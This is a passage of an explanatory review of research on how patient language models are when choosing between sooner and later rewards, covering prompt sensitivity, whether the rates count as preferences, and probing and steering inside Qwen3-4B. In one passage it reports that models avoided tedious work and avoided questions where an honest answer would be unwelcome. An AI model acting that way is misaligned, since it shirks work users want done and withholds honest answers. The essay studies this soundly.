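Many of the models recognized the job search as a textbook problem, so Cook and colleagues disguised it. In one mathematically equivalent version, the model owns an asset that pays a fixed dividend and receives offers to buy it in return for a regular payment. The table gives the discount factors that their regression predicts for average settings where the benefit or dividend is below the average offer, along with the rates per period.

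| Model | Asset sale: factor | Asset sale: rate | Job search: factor | Job search: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 72% | 0.82 | 22% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 462% | 0.64 | 56% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 213% | 0.47 | 114% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 4% | 0.44 | 127% |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 72% | 0.20 | 405% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 185% | 0.55 | 82% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 119% | 0.46 | 119% |

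Changing the story in the prompt changed the discount factor by up to about 0.5. Four of the seven models crossed a rate of one per period as a result, two upwards and two downwards.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the job-search figures partly reflect what a model has read about the textbook problem. If so, most of the models are less patient than they seem in the job search, while OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are more patient. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. Their explanation is hard to test if prior knowledge can either raise or lower the discount factor.

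The two stories also differ in how they define a period, which is a day in the job search but has no stated length in the asset sale. A model that took a period to be a month or a year would have reason to discount each one more. This could explain why four of the models were less patient when selling the asset, but OLMo 2 and Phi 4 were more patient.

### Instructions to be patient

If a prompt tells a model to care about the future, its discount rate should fall. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested this with 12 models. The prompt told the model to be "future-oriented" in one condition and "present-oriented" in another. The model then saw the study's eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that shrank from one question to the next. It gave the number of the first question where it would choose to wait.

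The study scored each model by the difference between its average discount factors under the two instructions, with a maximum possible score of 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close. They also responded to roles, becoming more patient as a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. GPT-4o tended to discount more when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. It may have misinterpreted the answer format, since a higher question number means less patience, but a model could easily associate "future" with a later question.

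Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. They would pass any test of whether irrelevant wording changes a model's answers, but their answers also stayed the same when an instruction should have changed them. Stable answers are evidence of a preference only if they also change when a relevant part of the prompt changes.

The test can be used to compare instructions, but it measures the rate itself poorly. The highest factor it can record for a three-week wait is 0.95, which is equivalent to a yearly δ of about 1.4, so even a perfectly patient model would appear to have a rate above one. The Hungarian test has the same problem. Just over half of the students were in its most patient group, and the factor for that group implies a yearly rate of roughly 360%.

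Answers also varied when the instruction stayed the same. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* reports that DeepSeek switched at the seventh question in one exchange and at the fifth when given the same questions again. Switching at the seventh question implies a yearly δ between about 150 and 490, while switching at the fifth implies one between 16 and 47. When the researchers asked why, DeepSeek replied that it had estimated a typical human answer and that both answers were plausible. A model's account of its own workings may be wrong. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who asked only once under each instruction could mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

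It also matters whose decision the model is making. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses a prompt in which the user is offered money now or later and asks the model for advice. GPT-4 had to answer as a survey participant choosing for itself. A model could reasonably advise a stranger to wait and still play an impatient participant, so different answers to the two prompts wouldn't be contradictory.

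### Prompt sensitivity and preferences

People's discount rates also depend on wording, as Frederick and Read found when they reversed their question about $100 and a wait of 30 years. So prompt sensitivity alone can't show that a model has no preferences, unless it also shows that people have none.

People who are more patient than others in one task tend to be more patient in another, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 in Lukinova and colleagues' experiment. Across the seven models in the table above, the rank correlation between the job search and the asset sale is about –0.47. In Buchanan and Foster's tests of risk aversion, the rank correlation with the original wording was 0.14 for the list and 0.57 for the synonyms. With only seven models in each comparison, any of these three correlations could be far from the true value, but there is little evidence so far that models' rankings are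 as stable as people's.

The effects of wording are also hard to correct for, because asking about an asset instead of a job made some models more patient and others less. A correction estimated on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

GPT-4's pooled rates stayed above one with both prompts, but two prompts are a small sample of possible wordings, and both asked the model to play a survey participant. The reasoning prompt lowered the rates to about 1.3 to 1.4, and another change of wording that lowered them as much would bring them below one.

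## What later models and other tests show

The rates above one come from a single model, GPT-4, answering as a survey participant. Researchers have since given choices over time to many other models and mostly report much lower discount rates. But they also changed the questions, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that newer models are more patient.

### Sixteen models choosing for a user

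*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each prompt told the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its reasoning. The larger sum varied in small steps, such as every whole dollar from $101 to $120 for the one-year wait. Each model answered every question 20 times, half of them with the options in the opposite order, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

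To estimate a model's discount rate, Fish and colleagues plotted how often it chose to wait for each later sum. For a perfectly consistent chooser with a rate of 5%, the plot is a step, because it never waits a year for less than about $105 and always waits for more. Fish and colleagues tried every rate from 0% to 20%, in increments of 0.1 percentage points, and kept the rate whose steps best fit the model's answers across all four waits. This method doesn't need the noise parameter or the choice formula that Goli and Singh used.

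The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 were below 8%. They are compounded continuously, but converting them to δ makes little difference when rates are this low, and gives a range of 0.039 to 0.121. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | All waits | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Consistency (all waits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
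| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |

At these rates, GPT-5 would have the user wait a month for an extra 45 cents and a year for an extra $4.80. At GPT-4's rate for dollars (a δ of 1.19), the same waits would require an extra $6.70 and $119.

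Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models may be allowing for the inconvenience of dealing with a later payment. Even a small allowance would produce the effect. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month rate of 24.8% means that it required about $2.09 extra to wait a month for $100, while its one-year rate would imply $1.01. In one of its 20 answers to the question, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It mentioned the risk of not being paid and the value of having cash at hand, and added that $5 wouldn't make up for the mental effort of keeping track of the payment.

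All six Claude models instead had a higher discount rate for five years than for one, which neither a fixed cost of waiting nor hyperbolic discounting can produce.

### Checks on the answers

The consistency score, which Fish and colleagues call reliability, measures how closely a model's answers match the best-fitting steps. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1, and one who chooses by coin flip scores 0.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.75, and all the other models scored at least 0.80. Newer models tended to score higher.

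A model can be consistent without understanding interest, so Fish and colleagues also measured competency. They added to the prompt that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual rate, between 1% and 20%, and offered the two sums just below the correct switching point and the two just above it. Guessing would score 0.5. The 15 models they tested scored between 0.94 and 1, so arithmetic errors can't have influenced the discount rates much.

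They then tested whether the rates changed with the user's name. Six of the models made the choices again for users with 36 different names, apparently with the one-year wait. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variance in the rates, while the names explained 0.31%, no more than chance would produce. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a detectable difference between men and women, with an average rate of 13.0% for typical women's names and 12.3% for typical men's names.

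This is reassuring, but changing a name is about the mildest change one can make to a prompt. The question, the format and the story stay the same, whereas Cook and colleagues found large changes when they replaced a job search with an equivalent asset sale. The 97.9% also depends on which models are compared. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was two or three times as high as some of the others', so the choice of model was bound to explain most of the variance unless the names had a large effect.

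### What the low rates rule out

Fish and colleagues couldn't have reported a rate above one. The rates they fitted to all four waits together stopped at 20%. Their separate one-month figures went higher, but the offers were too small to show a rate above one. The best one-month offer, $105, is worth about 80% a year, and no offer for a longer wait exceeded 32%.

But a rate above one would still have been easy to notice, because a chooser with such a rate would have taken the $100 in every question. The best fit would then have been 20%, the highest rate allowed, with a consistency score of about 0.75. No model's overall rate was close to 20%, so none of the 16 had a rate above one on this task.

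The reason their rates are so much lower than GPT-4's is less clear. The models are newer, but they were also told to reason and to choose for someone else, and they were offered dollars instead of tokens. The test didn't include GPT-4, only GPT-4o, which is a different model. Researchers could find out how much the questions matter by giving newer models the 63 questions that GPT-4 answered.

### Earlier tests of other models

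One early study seems to contradict Goli and Singh. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more patient than people, whereas Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5's choices did not depend on the size of the later reward, and so it had no discount rate.

Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between a reward today and a reward in one month. A point was worth a different amount on each date, and these exchange rates changed over 25 rounds. People from a representative US sample did the same task. The fitted formula gives a weight α to today's reward and 1 – α to the later one, so an α of 0.5 means no discounting. The estimates were 0.504 for GPT-3.5 and 0.513 for people. Subtracting one from the ratio α/(1 – α) gives the return needed for a month's wait, which was 1.6% for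 GPT-3.5 and 5.3% for people. Compounded over a year, these returns give annual discount rates (δ) of about 0.21 and 0.87.

These estimates allow for utility curvature, which was strong in GPT-3.5 (r = 0.53) and almost absent in people (r = 0.02). If GPT-3.5 had kept the same α and r when choosing between two fixed rewards, a formula that ignored curvature would have given a δ of about 0.51, which is still below one.

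It is doubtful, though, that GPT-3.5's α measures patience. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of task to study gambles, sharing money with another person, and a choice between meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5's estimates were nearly the same in all four:

| What the points bought | GPT-3.5: α | GPT-3.5: r | People: α | People: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in two possible outcomes | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.618 | 0.67 |
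| Money today and in a month | 0.504 | 0.53 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Money for oneself and for another | 0.512 | 0.48 | 0.735 | 0.67 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.51 | 0.583 | 0.61 |

When α and r are both one half, the best choice is to divide the points in the same ratio as the exchange rates. If a point buys 10 cents today and 20 cents in a month, a third of the points should go to today. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed something close to this rule whatever the points bought. A model that divides money between today and next month the way it divides points between meat and tomatoes will look patient, but it may be ignoring the delay.

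The format also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues offered 11 ready-made divisions instead of a free choice, GPT-3.5 became much less consistent and responded only about half as strongly to the exchange rates. When they wrote the exchange rate as points per unit of reward instead of units per point, it hardly responded at all. People became less consistent too, but not by as much. Chen and colleagues decided not to estimate GPT-3.5's preferences in either format. Goli and Singh gave GPT-3.5 only ready-made options, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile.

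*LLM economicus?* also used ready-made options. It offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a wait of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately, as low as $0. Before fitting a discount rate, it checked that a model preferred some money to none and didn't value the $1,000 more when it came later. Six of the nine failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models sometimes preferred $0 now to money later, an extreme case of the preference for the earlier date that Goli and Singh found in GPT-3.5.

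The three models that passed were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study by Rachlin and colleagues. A hyperbolic curve fitted the two GPT-4 models very well but Gemini poorly, so Gemini's result is less reliable. The paper charts the fitted k values without listing them, so we can't tell whether the yearly rates were above one.

The GPT-4 result is still useful because it comes from gpt-4-0613, the version Goli and Singh tested. The model again discounted steeply when the rewards were dollars instead of tokens, the sooner payment was immediate, and the prompt didn't include an instruction to act as a survey participant. Token rewards, a delayed sooner payment and the survey role therefore can't fully explain the original result. However, the prompt had GPT-4 give its answer before its reason, so it couldn't reason first.

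Asking a model to choose for a user could matter more. In the same study's gambles, GPT-4 chose differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. If this also holds for choices over time, part of the gap between GPT-4 and the 16 later models comes from the request to choose for someone else.

### The shape of the discount curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) focused more on the form of discounting than on the rate. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 in one to 60 months. For each delay, they found the later sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these points. Only the hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved as general ability rose.

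Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so this trend describes only the models they kept. They also conclude that hyperbolic discounting means the larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show this, since a hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.1 per day values $1,000 in a year at only about $27.

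The later rates for GPT-4o don't look very hyperbolic either. A hyperbolic curve through the five-year rate that Fish and colleagues found (6.0%) gives a one-month rate of 7.0%, but they measured 12.7%. When rates are this low, hyperbolic and exponential discounting are hard to tell apart. The higher one-month rate looks more like a small fixed cost of about 56 cents for any wait. The two studies used different prompts, so GPT-4o may have discounted hyperbolically in one and not in the other.

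### Newer models in 2026

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* tested whether more recent models take dates into account at all. It gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the ten-year payment about half of the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Changing the size of the reward made almost no difference. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and the Claude models chose the payment that would arrive in time 95% to 100% of the time, though the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

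This test suggests that fitted rates mean more for large models than for small ones, though it doesn't give a discount rate. Models also still differ from one another. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites another 2026 study, by Cedro and colleagues, that found differences in how models trade waiting time against money.

The table brings together the rates from all these tests.

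| Models | Study | Task and payoff | Estimated rate | Period | Above one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in a month, or more later | 1.3 to 2.1 | Year | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | Goli and Singh | Same | None | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chen and colleagues | 100 points divided between today and a month later | 0.016 (0.21 a year) | Month | No |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | *LLM economicus?* | Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 later | Steeper than people | – | Unclear |
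| GPT-4o | Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now, or $500 to $30,000 later | Hyperbolic, no rate given | – | Unclear |
| 12 models | *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* | Up to 20 cents in a week, or 20 cents in four weeks | At least 1.4, by design | Year | Always |
| Seven open-weight models | Cook and colleagues | Daily wage offers | Mostly 0.25 to 4 | Day | Some |
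| 16 models | Fish and colleagues | $100 now, or more later | 0.04 to 0.12 | Year | No |
| Gemini, Claude, Qwen3-8B | *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Kirby questionnaire, dollars | 0.6 to 0.8 | Year | No |
| Qwen3-4B | *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Same | 0.9 to 1.5 | Year | Depends on the delay |

In the tests with 20 cents and with $100, the range of offers determines the last column in advance. Two tests can also give rates that are both below one but differ in size. The rates for Claude and Gemini on the Kirby questionnaire are roughly ten times those that Fish and colleagues found for models from the same two families.

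### Why answers near market rates may not show patience

Most of the models that chose for a user had discount rates close to ordinary interest rates. Short-term US government debt paid roughly 3.5% to 5.5% a year during 2024 and 2025, and half of the 16 models had rates between 3.8% and 5.5%. These rates could reflect patience, but they could also reflect some knowledge of finance.

The standard economic model of spending over time keeps a person's own discount rate separate from the market interest rate. *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010) sets it out, and with ρ for the person's own rate and m for the market rate, the person chooses spending c in each period t to maximize

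Σ u(c) × e^(–ρt)

where u(c) is the satisfaction from spending c, while keeping

Σ c × e^(–mt) = Σ y × e^(–mt)

where y is income. The second line says that total spending and total income must have the same value today at the market rate. Patience (ρ) appears only in the first line. An offer of $100 now or $110 in a year changes only income, which appears only in the second line. The person should therefore take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate, and then use their own patience to decide when to spend it.

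Suppose anyone can borrow or save at 5%. The $110 is then worth $104.76 today, so someone with a personal rate of 200% should still choose it, borrow $104.76 against it, and spend that now. If the later sum is only $103, someone with a personal rate of 1% should take the $100 and save it, because it will grow to $105. Both people switch to the later sum at $105, so their choices don't show how patient they are.

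In practice, people pay more interest on loans than they earn on savings. Someone who can save at 4% and borrow at 20% should choose $100 now over any offer below $104 in a year, and should wait for any offer above $120. Between those amounts, the choice depends on whether they would otherwise be saving or borrowing, and so partly on their patience. The 11% rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview fall inside this range and are also compatible with financial reasoning, particularly when the model has no information about the user's finances.

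A rate above one is far outside the range, so GPT-4's answers can't have come from a correct calculation of this kind, unless it assumed that the participant couldn't borrow or might never be paid. The idea did appear in its reasoning, since its written reasons often mentioned what the tokens could earn elsewhere. *LLM economicus?* also notes that the rational rate for money depends on interest rates, and concludes that the steep discounting it reports is mostly irrational.

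Financial knowledge might also explain why the Claude models had higher rates for five years than for one. Shares have returned more than savings accounts on average, and someone investing for five years can more easily tolerate changes in their price. This is a guess, but an experimenter could check it by counting how often the models mention shares when explaining their answers for each wait.

Models' training data also includes writing about impatience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model explaining its answers identified the questions as a test of discount rates and cited the economist David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting. A model might draw on this literature when a prompt describes a survey participant, and on advice about saving when a prompt concerns a user's money. The same model could then have a high discount rate with the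 first prompt and a low one with the second.

An experimenter could test this by giving one model both prompts with identical sums and dates. It would also help to replace the money with something the user can't save, borrow or sell, such as one dinner with a friend this month or two next year. That choice has no market rate, so a model couldn't answer by comparing the offer with a savings account.

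## Whether the rate expresses a preference of the model

Three things could have produced GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 may have had its own preference for early rewards. It may have portrayed a survey participant, as the prompt asked, and supplied the impatience it associated with such a person. Or it may have answered questions of this form out of habit, without weighing tokens against time. The fixed lean toward the sooner option would be such a habit.

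All three can lead to the same δ on the same 63 questions. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something other than the amounts and dates.

| Change | Own preference | Portrayal | Response habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same role | δ stays about the same | δ stays about the same | δ may move a lot, for no economic reason |
| A different person to portray | Some of the impatience shows in every role | δ follows what the model expects of that person | δ moves only if the new words disturb the habit |
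| No role at all | δ stays about the same | δ may change completely | δ stays the same if the format does |
| The model must act on its choice | Actions match the answers | Actions match while the role lasts | Actions have no reason to match |

The explanations can also combine. Suppose GPT-4 portrayed someone with a δ of 0.5 and also had a lean that doubled the reward needed for an even choice. That person would need 1,500 tokens in a year to give up 1,000 now. The lean would raise the 1,500 to 3,000, making the apparent δ 2.

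### Can a system that never spends prefer money?

One objection to the first reading is that money and delay mean nothing to GPT-4. It couldn't buy anything with the tokens, and it kept no memory of a conversation, so it wasn't going to wait a month or three years for anything. Unlike a person, GPT-4 gave up nothing if it turned down 2,000 tokens next year.

The usual reply is to define a preference by behavior alone. Economists who use revealed-preference theory, which is associated with Paul Samuelson, infer what people want from what they choose, without asking what they feel. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

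This definition has support in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews theories of belief and desire to see which an AI system could satisfy. On one popular theory, which the paper takes from Robert Stalnaker, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held a related view, that a system has desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behavior. Neither theory requires a body, a bank account or consciousness.

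Other theories of desire do require consciousness. The hedonic theory holds that wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system that can't feel pleasure can't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act purely from duty, and want to, without taking any pleasure in it.

I find the behavioral reply convincing, but it establishes little about GPT-4. On Stalnaker's account, we can attribute desires to a system only together with beliefs. Answering "(1)" is a way of getting 1,000 tokens only for a system that believes the offer is real. If GPT-4 treated the payment as part of a story, its answer shows at most what a character in the story wants.

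The main examples in *AI Wellbeing* also involve much more behavior than a single answer. They are language agents, programs that give a language model a memory, goals and a way to make plans. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their replies in its plans. It would be hard to explain all those conversations without mentioning the party, but a "(1)" is easy to explain without mentioning a desire for tokens.

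Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, GPT-4's "(1)" wasn't a statement about which reward it preferred. This is a bigger problem for a survey, where the answer is the only evidence, than for a test in which the model then acts on its choice.

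A preference about money can also concern someone else's money, which the objection about spending overlooks. A trustee who manages a child's savings can care a lot about when the money arrives. Buchanan and Foster study this kind of preference, which they describe as the default a model applies when the person delegating a decision hasn't specified the trade-off. If a model handled someone's refunds and kept accepting $1,000 now over $2,000 in a year, it would have a discount rate above one in every sense that mattered to that person. The closest evidence comes from Fish and colleagues, who had 16 models choose for a user and found rates far below one in all of them.

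### Five premises

If behavior can be enough for a preference, the case for attributing one to GPT-4 rests on five premises:

1. Its choices respond to the terms on offer.
2. They are consistent with one another.
3. They survive rewording.
4. They carry over to other tasks.
5. They guide what it does when something is at stake.

GPT-4 meets the first premise. With both prompts, it chose to wait more often when the interest rate was higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't. So GPT-4 wasn't simply ignoring the amounts, but it could still have a fixed bias toward one option.

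Goli and Singh tested only a small part of the second premise. Consistency covers several conditions, and Buchanan and Foster use six of them to check whether a model's choices can count as a preference. One is transitivity, which rules out choosing in circles. A trader can exploit anyone who chooses in circles with a "money pump", a series of paid swaps that leaves them with what they started with and less money. GPT-4 could not choose in circles, because every question included the same 1,000 tokens in one month as an option. A test for circles would also need choices between two of the later rewards.

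The existing data allow one check across different delays. The experiment offered a total of 1,059 tokens for waiting one more month at 100% interest, and a total of 1,057 tokens for waiting three more months at 25%. The first offer is both larger and earlier, so if GPT-4 waited more often for the second, no discount rate could explain it.

Buchanan and Foster measure completeness, another of the six conditions, as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. The pre-written reply made GPT-4 less likely to answer that it had no preferences, so the experiment partly imposed completeness instead of testing it. A model may have learned to deny having preferences as a stock phrase, so the denial isn't strong evidence against a preference. But the pre-written reply hides how often GPT-4 would have declined to rank the rewards.

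*Mind the Gap* (2026) let models facing moral dilemmas answer that the two actions were equal or that it depended, and treated such answers as a sign that the model's preference was indeterminate. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) left Claude out of its comparison of general principles with concrete cases because Claude gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. GPT-4 had no neutral option in the choices over tokens. If it had been given one and had used it for most questions, a δ fitted to the few remaining answers would have been weak evidence about its preferences.

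The result on the third premise depends on which claim has to hold under both prompts. GPT-4 still discounted at more than 100% a year after the switch to the reasoning prompt, but its discount rate was no longer about 2.

The fourth premise is almost untested for GPT-4. *LLM economicus?* also found steep discounting in the same version, which shows some carry-over, but only to another set of questions about money now or later. A harder test would use a task in which patience matters but nobody mentions a discount rate, like the job search that Cook and colleagues gave to other models.

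Preferences can carry over between tasks in some models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers watched models play strategic games and estimated what each model valued and how it departed from the best play for those values. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in others. But the researchers had assigned the models priorities through 24 character descriptions, so the games may show that an assigned character carries over, which fits the portrayal reading as well as the first one.

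### Choices with something at stake

The GPT-4 experiment is furthest from testing the fifth premise. Nobody gave GPT-4 any tokens, and its answers had no consequences. Wang and colleagues criticize much of the research on AI preferences for this reason, including studies such as *Alignment Revisited* that describe models' choices as revealed preferences but use only imaginary situations.

In their own method, they gave 20 models a choice between two tasks. Each model had to name its choice on the first line and then start on that task, so the choice determined which work it did. In one experiment, a model could do a number of items or twice as many, for example 10 or 20 conversions from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, like the conversions, and others were creative, like writing metaphors. When the two kinds needed about the same amount of text, the models usually chose the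 shorter version more often for the tedious tasks. The difference was larger in more capable models.

The models also preferred questions that led to the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues note that nothing obvious in training would teach a model to avoid tedious work. Users want such work done, so it is hard to explain the models' avoidance of it as an imitation of what users want.

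The stakes are still limited because the models choose a task and do it in a single response. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the models do what they have just said they will do. The evidence for a preference would be stronger if models worked harder to get something they preferred. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to motivate models this way and found no reliable effect.

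A similar design could test patience without money. A model could choose between immediately answering one question it likes and answering three such questions after converting 80 temperatures. Varying the number of conversions and questions would give a discount rate per conversion instead of per year, though the rate would reflect dislike of tedium as well as impatience. But the model would have to get through this wait, unlike a 37-month delay in a conversation that ends after one answer.

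Even a model that met all five premises might be playing a role, because a good actor also responds to the terms, stays consistent and acts in character, whatever the wording. Experimenters have to change or remove the role to distinguish a preference from a portrayal.

### Changing the role

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* compared a prompt that told the models to forget they were AI and fully simulate a human with one that told them to act as an AI agent. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini tended to be future-oriented when they acted as an AI. They also became more patient as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. For these two models, an estimated rate depends heavily on who the prompt says is choosing, as the portrayal reading predicts.

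The other ten models fit that reading less well. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question, and the researchers compare such models to random number generators. Others gave one fixed answer to everything. None of the 12 models' answers depended on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States. The differences between the models suggest that the right reading may vary by model, and the study didn't include GPT-4.

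Assigning a model a role sometimes has only a small effect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models questions that psychologists had used to show biases in people. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Telling the models to think like a rational investor made their answers only slightly more rational. The researchers suggest that the human-like answers come partly from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and developers train the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. If so, some human-like tendencies are in the model before any prompt assigns it a role.

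Preferences with that origin could still be the model's own. People also get many of their preferences from their upbringing. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched the target. On a behavioral definition, the model then had that preference, even though someone else had chosen it.

### How well a model can portray people

The portrayal reading assumes that a model can work out what a person would choose. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 life stories, each covering a person's work, family, income and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. They asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs after telling it that it was an adult American.

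For direct answers, the researchers also wrote the beginning of GPT-5.4's reply, which said it preferred the life of the person in one of the options, so GPT-5.4 only had to supply the option's letter. As in the GPT-4 experiment, the model had no easy way to decline.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. People are inconsistent and differ from one another, so nobody could predict their preferences perfectly. After allowing for both, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified what most people preferred in 86% of pairs when answering directly and in 92% with reasoning. The margins of error include 100%.

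Picking the more popular life is easier than weighing one good against another, so they also estimated how much income people and GPT-5.4 would give up for other things. The table shows GPT-5.4's valuations relative to people's, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| What income is traded for | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A longer life | 45% higher than people's | 127% higher |
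| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

The direct answers were close enough to the human ones that the differences could be due to chance. With reasoning, the value of a longer life was clearly too high compared with the human answers. But in the GPT-4 experiment, reasoning brought the discount rates closer to human ones. Asking a model to reason first therefore doesn't reliably make it a better stand-in for people.

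GPT-5.4 couldn't have copied these trade-offs from published results, because the researchers collected its answers before releasing their survey. It must have drawn on something more general in what people write about their lives. But its answers described the average American, and its predictions didn't get noticeably better when the researchers gave it a respondent's age, sex and family situation, and even their answers to questions about risk and time preferences.

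These results concern income, longevity and working conditions, not discount rates. None of the choices was between a sooner and a later reward, and a longer life isn't a delayed reward. The study does make it plausible that a model can portray human trade-offs fairly well, at least a model released almost three years after the version of GPT-4 that Goli and Singh used. If GPT-4 was portraying people in 2023, it did so badly, since its discount rate in kroner was four to five times that of Danish adults.

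GPT-5.4 might also have portrayed the impatient participants described in research on discounting, instead of people in general. Researchers could check this by asking a model what most participants would choose and, separately, what it would choose with no role. If both questions gave a δ around 2, portrayal alone would explain the rate poorly. If only the first did, the rate would be the model's prediction about people. Abdel Haq and colleagues always told GPT-5.4 to be an American, so their main results can't show what it would choose without a role.

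### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers can also look at the calculations that lead to a choice. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate lines of evidence about its beliefs and desires. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. With open-weight models, researchers can read and change these numbers while the model runs.

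In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the researchers trained a simple formula, called a probe, to tell Qwen3-4B's short-term choices from its long-term ones using only the model's activations. At the best layer, the probe was right 99.2% of the time. They also copied activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones changed its choice. These two tests and a third method pointed to layers 17 to 35. Information about how far away something was became a clear lean towards one option at the point where the user's message ended and the model's reply began.

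They then pushed the model's choices in one direction by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, a technique called steering. The most effective steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. It also shifted the model's open-ended writing from immediate problems towards long-term strategy. Somewhat stronger steering made the writing worse.

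The steering result shows that something inside Qwen3-4B affects its choices between the short and long term. But the researchers didn't measure a discount rate before and after steering, so the result doesn't show how much δ would change. The choice was best read from layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The same layers also carried unrelated information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so they aren't dedicated to patience.

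An internal cause of this kind isn't necessarily a preference, because every answer has one, including an answer given out of habit. If a model always picked the first option listed, researchers could find the activations responsible and probably make it pick the second by changing them. To count as a preference for early rewards, the internal signal would have to follow the value of each option in different situations, rising with the amount and falling with the delay.

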